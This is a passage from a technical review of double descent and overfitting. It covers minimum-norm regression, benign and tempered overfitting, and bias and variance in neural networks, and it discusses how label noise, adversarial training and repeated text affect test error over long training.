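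Suppose the missing share, 1 − φ, equals 1/(1 + d/n), and again ‖w*‖² = 5σ². No model with fewer than n parameters beats predicting zero. The lowest excess risk is about 4.6σ², at roughly 5.4 parameters per example, which is well past the point of exact fit. This is only 8% below the excess risk of predicting zero.

Hastie and colleagues say that both bias and variance can fall past the peak in such problems. But in this example the bias, counting the missing features, is (1 − φn/d)‖w*‖². It rises because φ grows more slowly than d, so the second descent comes entirely from the fall in variance.

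In *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) also keep the problem fixed. Their signal has D coefficients with a total squared size of 1 on average, and the model estimates d of them from n noisy Fourier samples. If σ² is the total noise energy, the lowest risk beyond d = n is 1 − (1 − σ²)n/D, reached when the model includes all D coefficients. Xu and colleagues conclude that the noise level and n/D together determine which side of the peak has the lower minimum. Their formulas imply a simpler rule, that the largest model has the lowest risk whenever σ² is below 1, and predicting zero is best when σ² is above 1. With n/D = ½ and σ² = 0.2, the largest model has a risk of 0.6, while no model with d < n has a risk below 1.

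Large models gain much more when the signal lies in directions where the inputs vary strongly. In another example by Hastie and colleagues, the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities that determine the label. Each extra feature adds information about these quantities, and the risk falls throughout the range d > n.

A formula from statistical physics, which Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use, gives the size of this effect. Its derivation is not rigorous, but it matches simulations closely. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the population covariance, and let v_i² be the variance that direction i contributes to the noise-free labels. Find the number α for which

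Σ λ_i/(λ_i + α) = n,

and write ℓ_i for λ_i/(λ_i + α). The population risk of the minimum-norm solution, including label noise, is then approximately

A [Σ (1 − ℓ_i)² v_i² + σ²], with A = n/(n − Σ ℓ_i²).

The solution loses a fraction α/(λ_i + α) of the signal in direction i, as ridge regression with penalty α would. With isotropic inputs, α = d/n − 1, which is 9 in the example with 5,000 features, and the formula gives the same risk as before.

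The other case from the previous section has 500 training examples, 50 directions of variance 1 and 4,950 directions of variance 0.0001. If the labels depend only on the 50 strong directions, α is about 0.001, so the solution leaves about a thousandth of the signal unlearned. Its excess risk is about 0.22σ², compared with 0.11σ² for least squares on the 50 strong directions alone.

The condition number L/μ is about 100,000 in this problem, compared with 1,070 in the isotropic one. Both problems violate the condition of Lei and Ying's theorem, yet the model with the larger condition number predicts far better. The low-curvature directions that make its condition number so large also act as an implicit ridge penalty, which keeps the variance moderate.

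### When fitting the noise does no harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, characterise the problems in which the minimum-norm solution fits noisy labels exactly and its excess risk still goes to zero. They order the eigenvalues of the population covariance from largest to smallest and describe those after the first k by two effective ranks:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)/λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)²/(Σ_{i>k} λ_i²).

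If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks are simply their number. Unequal eigenvalues make the ranks smaller.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1. If k* exceeds a certain fixed fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise, leaving out constants and factors of log(1/δ), it is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

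λ_1‖w*‖² max(√(r_0/n), r_0/n) + σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The expected excess risk is also at least a constant times the second term, so the theorem bounds the error from noise both above and below. The k* strongest directions behave like an ordinary regression with k* parameters and contribute k*/n to this error. The solution spreads the rest of the noise across many weak directions, where it has little effect on predictions for new inputs, and this contributes n/R_{k*}.

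In the example with 50 strong directions, k* is 50 for any b up to 9.9, and the two noise terms are each about 0.1, so their sum is close to the 0.22 from the physics formula. With 5,000 isotropic features and the same b, k* is 0 and n/R_0 is 0.1, so the noise again adds little error. But r_0/n is 10, so the theorem gives no useful bound on how much of the signal is lost.

For a fixed covariance with infinitely many features, benign overfitting requires eigenvalues that decay just fast enough to have a finite sum:

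- With λ_i = 1/(i ln²(i + 1)), r_k grows like k ln k, so k* is of order n/ln n. Both k*/n and n/R_{k*} are then of order 1/ln n, and overfitting is benign.
- With λ_i = 1/i², r_k is about k, so k* grows in proportion to n. The noise never stops doing harm, and overfitting is not benign.

Even in the benign case, the excess risk shrinks so slowly that halving it requires roughly squaring the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues find many more benign problems when the number of features grows faster than n. These problems can be benign even if the eigenvalues decay exponentially, provided the inputs also contain faint isotropic noise. The total variance of that noise must grow more slowly than n but must not be exponentially small.

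The condition that r_0 be small compared with n matters even when the labels have no noise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives a model in which new inputs have variance γ along one informative direction and variance 1 along d others. Every training input has the same informative coordinate √γ, every training label is 1, and the uninformative parts of different training inputs are orthogonal. Here r_0 is 1 + d/γ, and the exact fit predicts well only when n is much larger than d/γ.

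With γ = 100, d = 50,000 and n = 500, the exact fit captures half of the signal and has a test error of 0.25, compared with 1 for predicting zero. Doubling every parameter captures the whole signal and lowers the test error to 0.01, although it changes each training prediction from 1 to 2. The test error falls throughout gradient descent from zero, so the model does not overfit, but training stops too early, when the training error reaches zero. Ranade and Sahai show that the best combination of training inputs needs only about 15 examples to reach a test error of 0.25.

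### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues divide training methods into three classes by how their expected risk behaves as n grows. A method is benign if its risk converges to the lowest possible value, tempered if it converges to a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if it goes to infinity. In classification, catastrophic means no better than random guessing. The classes also apply to methods that do not interpolate.

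The physics formula can be applied to kernel regression, which is least squares on a possibly infinite set of features defined by a similarity function. If the eigenvalues decay like i^(−a) with a > 1, Σ ℓ_i² approaches (1 − 1/a)n. The factor A then tends to a, the signal term vanishes, and the population risk converges to aσ². For λ_i = 1/i², a = 2, so overfitting is tempered, with an excess risk of σ². If the eigenvalues decay at least as fast as i^(−log i), A grows without limit and overfitting is catastrophic. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes all of these cases benign.

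The Laplace kernel and the tangent kernel of wide ReLU networks belong to the tempered class. When the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface, the exponent a is 1 + 1/k, so the excess risk approaches σ²/k, which is a tenth of the noise variance when k = 10. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic without a penalty because its eigenvalues decay much faster.

Neural networks trained to an exact fit also appear to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard type of image-recognition network, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. Adding training images did not remove the effect of the flipped labels. In most of their classification experiments, the test error rose by roughly one percentage point for each percentage point of labels flipped. On pictures of the digits 0 and 1, networks whose training was stopped early came close to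 benign. These experiments used data sets of moderate size, so they do not show how the largest current models behave.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) defines benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting for classifiers by how predictions vary between training sets. Every interpolating classifier stores all the label noise of its training set. Overfitting is benign if none of that noise affects predictions on new inputs, tempered if predictions vary between training sets but are right on average, and catastrophic if the average prediction is wrong for some share of inputs. Catastrophic overfitting therefore comes from bias under this definition, but from variance in the regression theorem of Mallinar and colleagues, so a method can be catastrophic under one definition and not the other.

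### Bias and variance in neural networks

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal et al., 2018) found that both bias and variance fell as networks got wider. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang et al., 2020) found that variance first rose and then fell with width, while bias fell throughout. The two results are compatible if most of the networks in the first study were past the width at which variance peaks.

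The test error is the sum of the bias and variance curves plus the label noise. It shows double descent if the hump in the variance is high, and falls as the network grows if the hump is low. In either case, bias falls as these networks grow, whereas in minimum-norm regression on isotropic inputs it rises with every parameter added beyond n.

Bias can rise in networks too, as Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) show in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. It learns by predicting the noise in noisy copies of training images, under squared loss. With n images and m noisy copies of each, it has nm training pairs, but the m copies of one image are closely related.

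Urfin and colleagues first calculate the risk for a network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights. The test loss falls until the number of hidden units is about n, then rises to a peak at nm. It then falls again but settles above its earlier minimum. Variance falls after the peak, as in ordinary regression. Bias starts to grow before the peak, keeps growing after it and levels off at a high value.

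They then trained U-Nets, the usual networks for this task, on small greyscale photographs of faces. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters. For each size, they estimated bias and variance from ten models trained on separate sets of 2,048 photographs, with four noisy copies of each photograph. Variance again fell after the peak. Bias rose, reached a maximum and then settled at a positive level. The true target is unknown for photographs, so the bias estimate includes a constant, but it is the same for every model size and so cannot cause the rise.

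The cause is the training objective. With many noisy copies of each image, the function that minimises the loss moves every noisy picture towards the training images. Suppose the picture is a lightly blurred photograph of a new person. The model should produce a sharp photograph of that person, but a model that has memorised its training set produces the nearest training image. Averaging these outputs over many training sets gives a mixture of other people's faces, which is still wrong. A larger model comes closer to the function that minimises the loss, so its bias grows.

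With a single noisy copy per image, the random-weight network behaves as in ordinary regression, and its test loss after the peak drops below the earlier minimum. The harm appears with as few as two copies, and standard training runs use about two thousand. Regularisation removes the harm, so test loss falls steadily with model size when the random-weight network uses the best ridge penalty or the U-Nets stop training at the best time.

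Urfin and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, in which they say bias and variance both fall after the peak. The measurements by Yang and colleagues fit that description, but it is not a general rule, because bias rises in the isotropic regression above, which is supervised.

### Does double descent refute the trade-off?

Belkin and colleagues (2019) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias-variance trade-off*. They observed it in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles, and presented the classical U-shaped curve as the left part of a longer one. These results make it hard to defend textbook warnings that a larger model must eventually predict worse.

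A weaker form of the trade-off remains, because some lower bounds on variance apply to every method. In the earlier problem of estimating θ from n measurements with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Cramér–Rao inequality implies that an estimator with bias b(θ) has a variance of at least (1 + b′(θ))²σ²/n. If the bias stays between −B and B while θ ranges over an interval of length 10B, then b′ is at least −0.2 somewhere in the interval, and the variance there is at least 0.64σ²/n. A method can keep its variance below this level throughout the interval only if its bias goes outside the range −B to B for some values of θ.

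In *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020) prove bounds of this kind for harder problems, including high-dimensional regression, and find that the strength of the trade-off differs greatly between problems. Such bounds limit the combinations of bias and variance that any method can reach, but both can still fall as a network grows if the smaller network was far from the limit. Minimum-norm regression at d = n is about as far from that limit as possible, which is why adding parameters there helps so much.

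In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that for several of the methods studied by Belkin and colleagues, the second descent disappears when the horizontal axis shows an effective number of parameters instead of the raw count. The effective number depends on how strongly predictions respond to the training labels. Curth and colleagues do not extend the argument to deep networks.

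We can test the idea with minimum-norm regression. Its prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and one measure of effective parameters is n times the expected sum of the squared weights. With n = 500, this measure is about 56 for both d = 50 and d = 5,000, so it rates the large model as no more complex than the small one, and the curve folds back on itself. However, the measure equals the variance multiplied by n/σ², so variance rises with complexity by definition. The measure also ignores bias. In the table above, the two models have excess risks of 0.11 and 4.6 despite having the same effective number of parameters.

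Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that these findings do not contradict classical learning theory. That theory's theorems guarantee a small generalisation gap when the model class is simple, or when training gives up some fit for simplicity. A network that can fit random labels meets neither condition, so the theorems do not apply to it. No such guarantee could cover an exact fit to noisy labels, because the gap is then at least the noise level.

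Sterkenburg and colleagues mainly criticise the explanation that has replaced the classical one. Many researchers now say that training picks the simplest model that fits the data, for example the one with the smallest norm, and that simple models predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the classical theorems are about simple classes of models, and that they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. Without one, the claim that simple models predict well rests on an unstated assumption about the problem.

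Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, argue that double descent is compatible with a preference for simple models, because a prior distribution on the parameters can regularise even a very large model. They illustrate double descent with polynomials of degree up to 50 fitted to 20 noisy points on a sine curve. The test error is lowest around degree 5, peaks near degree 20 and then falls again. They recommend skipping model selection and using a large model. But they compare degree 50 only with the peak, which does not show that it predicts as well as degree 5. Their argument also leaves open where a suitable prior comes from.

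Which exact fit has the smallest norm depends on the units of the features. Suppose a model has two features and a single training example, with input (1, 1) and label 1. The minimum-norm fit gives both features a weight of ½. If we multiply the second feature by 10, the model can still represent the same functions, but the second feature now contributes 99% of the prediction in the minimum-norm fit. When a model has fewer parameters than examples, by contrast, rescaling the features doesn't change the least-squares predictions.

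Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, measured this effect with polynomials. They varied how strongly the scaling favoured low degrees and added up the test error over three target functions. Below the point of exact fit, the error depended heavily on the number of parameters and not at all on the scaling. Above it, the number of parameters made little difference and the scaling mattered, but a wide range of scalings gave good results. Someone using a large model therefore has to choose a suitable scaling instead of a suitable number of parameters, and the scaling is easier to get right.

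The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is a partial answer to Sterkenburg and colleagues, because it shows that the minimum-norm solution predicts well for certain covariances. But it applies only to problems where the eigenvalues of the covariance decay in a particular way and w* is not too long. With isotropic inputs and ten parameters per example, the same preference for small norm loses nine tenths of the signal.

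## Does longer training keep helping neural networks?

Whether longer training helps a neural network depends largely on its data. The test error of an image classifier trained on clean labels often falls for as long as training continues. But test error can start to rise while the training loss is still falling if some labels are wrong, the same text repeats many times, or an attacker alters the inputs.

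Test error that rises during training doesn't necessarily contradict the PL theorems, because their conditions may fail, as they do for networks that can fit any labels. Even where the conditions hold, the risk can rise while staying below the bound. Lei and Ying's theorem seems to imply that networks should be trained as accurately as possible, and experiments can still show whether this is safe.

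The question arises only when training reuses data. During the first pass, every example is new to the model, so each stochastic gradient equals the gradient of the population risk on average. From the second pass on, the model has already adapted to the examples it sees, so the empirical and population risks can diverge.

### Wrong labels

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) mislabelled 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained ResNets of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). The narrowest networks could not fit the training set, and their test error fell throughout training. Networks of medium width could only just fit it, and their test error fell and then rose. In the widest networks, test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent.

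Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by treating training time as a kind of model size. They define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. They expect test error to peak when this number, which grows with width and training time, is close to n. Early stopping should then help only networks that can barely fit their data.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and between 0 and 10% wrong labels. With clean labels, the test error fell throughout training at every width, although effective complexity grows with training time even then. In the standard-width network and a wider one, a second peak appeared at about 2.5% wrong labels. At slightly higher noise levels, the test error was still lowest at the end of training. At 10%, it was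 lower at the first minimum than at the end, so stopping early was better. Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite in one of their experiments with 10% wrong labels, so the noise level at which early stopping becomes better depends on the training set-up.

Stephenson and Lee suggest that networks learn some useful features slowly and that label noise mainly affects the features they learn quickly. A least-squares problem with two parameters shows how this could produce double descent. Let the fast direction have eigenvalue 1 and the slow one 0.01, each with a starting squared error of 1. Suppose that fitting the noise eventually adds 0.5 to the squared error in the fast direction and nothing in the slow one. After time t of gradient flow, the total squared error is

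e^(−2t) + 0.5(1 − e^(−t))² + e^(−0.02t).

The test error falls from 2 to 1.31 at about t = 1.2, rises to 1.41 at about t = 3.9 and then falls towards 0.5. If the noise adds 2 instead of 0.5, the first minimum is 1.66 and the final value is 2, so it is better to stop early. The training objective satisfies the PL condition in both cases.

The example depends heavily on where the noise is. Independent label noise of variance σ² adds σ²/(nλ) in a direction with eigenvalue λ, so it adds 100 times as much in the slow direction as in the fast one. The error would then end far above its first minimum. Stephenson and Lee's experiments give some support to their assumption. When they kept only the 100 strongest principal components of the training images, double descent disappeared and the network predicted less well, as expected if the discarded components contained useful, slowly learned features.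 Replacing the network's last layer at each stage of training with an approximation to its fully trained version also removed double descent and, with noisy labels, lowered the test error.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) similarly explains double descent over training time as the sum of two bias-variance trade-offs that reach their minima at different times, and shows that it can occur in underparameterised models too. However, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which tested convolutional networks with 20% wrong labels, found it only in networks wide enough to interpolate. The narrower ones might have needed more than the 4,000 epochs they received. Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, also proposes an explanation based on two time scales.

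Wrong labels may not be the only cause of double descent over training time. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes networks that sort simulated particle collisions into four classes. Double descent appeared when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were balanced. The unbalanced data set had 7 million events and the balanced one 800,000, so the difference in size could also explain the result.

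Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained networks for much longer in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, using CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. Their largest network, with six hidden layers, learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again. Two smaller networks, trained for a million epochs, eventually fitted the wrong labels equally well, but neither showed a second descent. The test loss levelled off in the network with four hidden layers and rose in the one with two.

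Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network benign overfitting, but they used only one size of training set, so their results do not show that the excess risk goes to zero as the training set grows. They link the second descent to a single neuron in an early layer whose activation became very large around epoch 7,000. Similar neurons appeared in the smaller networks, but only shortly before training ended, so a second descent might have followed with longer training.

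The PL theorems do not cover this experiment. The training loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, no classifier can have an expected cross-entropy below 1.27 on this data. Under Lei and Ying's condition, the training loss can fall on average at most a quarter below the best population model's loss, provided that PL also holds at that model. The lowest attainable training loss would then be at least 0.95, but these networks fit nearly all the labels.

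It is still unclear why fitted noise does so little harm late in training. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, use the tangent kernel to separate the directions in which training has reduced the loss from a "reservoir" in which it has not. They prove that noise in the reservoir cannot affect predictions on new inputs, because it never changes the parameters. Under squared loss, though, the model has not fitted the noise in the reservoir. A network trained to an exact fit has fitted all the noise, so the result explains the benefit of stopping early better than it explains a second descent.

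Litman and Guo use the randomness of small batches to bound the effect of noise that the model does fit. With batch size b, this noise changes test predictions by at most order ηT/√n + η√(T/b), whereas the effect of real patterns grows like ηT. The noise therefore has a relatively small effect when n is large and training is long, but the bound still grows with T and does not predict that the test error will fall again.

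### Training against attacks

Adversarial training is meant to protect a classifier against small changes to its input that an attacker chooses to cause mistakes. At every step, an attack algorithm searches for the most damaging change to each training image within a fixed radius, and the classifier then learns from the altered images. The robust test error is the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack.

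Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this error reached an early minimum and then rose while the robust training loss kept falling. Their results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel were:

| Data set | Largest change per pixel | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
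| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest error is slightly too optimistic because it was picked using the test set. But with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, chance variation is only about half a percentage point, too small to explain a rise of eight points.

On CIFAR-10, the error was lowest shortly after the first cut in the step size, at epoch 100. Reducing the step size more smoothly made the minimum worse and did not prevent the later rise in error. Weight penalties, data augmentation and larger networks did not prevent it either. With early stopping, the original form of adversarial training had an error of 43.2%, which matched the 43.4% of a newer method that had been credited with a substantial improvement. Only extra unlabelled data gave better results than early stopping alone, and only at some epochs.

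Rice and colleagues added no wrong labels, but Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that the attacks create label noise. An altered picture of a cat may look less clearly like a cat, yet it is still labelled "cat" with full certainty. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this noise that increases with the ambiguity of the original images and, when the attack radius is small, with the radius. This agrees with *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), which reports less overfitting at a radius of 2/255 than at larger radii.

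Dong and colleagues also tested the explanation with ordinary training on a fixed set of altered images. The test error rose when the changes came from an attack, but not when they were random, even though the random changes were much larger. In a large network trained adversarially with a constant step size, the robust test error fell, rose, and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In medium-sized networks it only fell and then rose, and in a small network it fell throughout. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same three patterns with wrong labels.

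Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the overfitting to particular training images. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods and ten random seeds, and stopped each at its best epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images under attack. All 60 networks of a larger architecture misclassified the same 1,559. When they replaced some of the easier images with these hard ones, overfitting got worse.

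They then trained networks to imitate the probabilities predicted by another robust network, the teacher. Averaged over five methods, robust accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points from its peak when the teacher was confident about the hard images, but by only 0.5 points when it was unsure about them. Their explanation is similar to that of Dong and colleagues. If a network cannot represent the features that determine an image's label, the label acts as noise, just as missing features act as label noise in least squares. When the teacher is unsure, the network is not pushed to memorise such labels.

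The PL theorems would apply here only if the worst-case loss satisfied PL. That loss is a maximum over possible attacks, so it can also have kinks, which would violate the smoothness assumption.

### Repeated text

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers measure the same cross-entropy loss on training text and on new text, which makes these experiments easier to compare with the theorems. Text also contains unavoidable label noise, since many words can continue the same sentence.

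According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), repeating a text for a few epochs is almost as good as training on the same amount of new text. With many more repetitions, such as 44 epochs, the loss sometimes rose partway through training.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained small language models on between 10 and 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, the loss on held-out text was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum held-out loss in fewer epochs.

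Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found the same dependence on model size. With the training text fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when the amount of text grew in proportion to the model. They adapted the step-size schedule to the length of each run, so longer runs were not held back by a schedule designed for shorter ones.

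They also compared repetition with training once on an equal amount of new text. If z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, repetition raises the loss by about

0.02 z^1.07 bits per byte.

With five unique tokens per parameter, this comes to 0.02 after 6 epochs and about 0.07 after 16. Repeated epochs may still have helped even if the loss is higher than with new text, so a higher loss alone does not show overfitting. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same text ended with a higher loss than the single epoch, so longer training did harm in those cases.

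A simple least-squares model may explain why the turning point in Yang and colleagues' experiment stayed at a similar number of epochs when the amount of text grew tenfold. Suppose each of n training inputs has a component of squared length c that no other input shares. The corresponding eigenvalue of the empirical covariance is about c/n, so gradient descent with learning rate η needs about n/(ηc) steps to fit that component and so memorise the example. With a fixed batch size, a number of steps proportional to n is a fixed number of epochs. Components that all inputs share, which represent common patterns, have eigenvalues that do not depend on n, so the number of steps needed to learn them does not grow with the dataset.

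Regularisation can prevent a larger model from overfitting a fixed set of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that adding epochs and parameters eventually leads to overfitting under existing recipes. The best weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at every step much as a ridge penalty does, was 30 times the usual value. With regularisation tuned, the loss fell steadily as models grew. This does not show that the loss would keep falling with more epochs.

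Averaging the predictions of several independently trained models delays the turning point in training time. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the late rise in validation loss and moved the minimum to a later epoch. Four models together had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than a single model of twice the width, with the same amount of computation. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithm is natural.)

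To explain the delay, they analyse least squares on random features with as many parameters as examples and no label noise. If E models train on the same data with different random features, the expected test loss of their average is

shared error + (variance between models)/E.

The variance between models grows like √t with training time t, while the error they share stays bounded. Averaging E models reduces the variance to order √t/E, so the best stopping time depends on E and on how the shared error changes during training. If the shared error falls towards its limit like 1/√t, the best stopping time is proportional to E, so using eight times as many models allows training to last eight times as long. If it falls like 1/t, the best stopping time is proportional to E^(2/3), and the same increase allows training to last four times as long. If the shared error reaches a minimum during training,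 the best stopping time remains bounded however many models there are.

This model overfits even without label noise because it is exactly at the double-descent peak, where L/μ is huge and the theorems' condition fails. Yang and colleagues find that variance eventually stops growing when the numbers of parameters and examples differ.

### Memorised images and other measures of success

A diffusion model that fully minimises its training loss memorises its training images. Urfin and colleagues note that this holds unless the number of images grows exponentially with their dimension, so collecting more images cannot realistically prevent memorisation in such a model.

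If the least-squares calculation for text also applies to images, having more images allows longer training before memorisation begins. The number of steps before the model fits the details of individual images would be proportional to the number of images, n, so doubling the collection would double the time available. In a run of fixed length, the model also sees each image less often when the collection is larger.

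The answer can also depend on how researchers measure success. Urfin and colleagues cite work by Marion and Wu in which a standard score for image quality showed double descent over training time, but the test loss did not. According to Dong and colleagues, the epoch of adversarial training with the best accuracy under attack is often not the one with the best accuracy on unaltered images. The measures agreed in the language modelling experiments of *Pre-training under infinite compute*, where the changes to training also improved benchmark results by 9%.

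The table compares the main experiments on three points that matter for the curvature claim. The experiments that use the same loss for training and testing are the most directly comparable to the theorems. In all of these experiments, the test loss can rise, and all of them involve label noise.

| Experiment | Label noise | Data reused | Same loss in training and testing | Test curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
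| Nakkiran and colleagues, wide networks | 20% wrong labels | yes | no, cross-entropy and classification error | falls, rises, falls |
| Stephenson and Lee, clean labels | none added | yes | no, cross-entropy and classification error | falls throughout |
| Kubo and colleagues, largest network | 30% wrong labels | yes | yes | falls, rises, falls |
| Rice and colleagues | none added, but attacks may create it | yes | no, worst-case loss and worst-case error | falls, then rises |
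| Yang and colleagues, language models | natural ambiguity of text | yes | yes | falls, then rises |
| Urfin and colleagues, large diffusion models | noise added to the images | yes | yes | lowest with early stopping |
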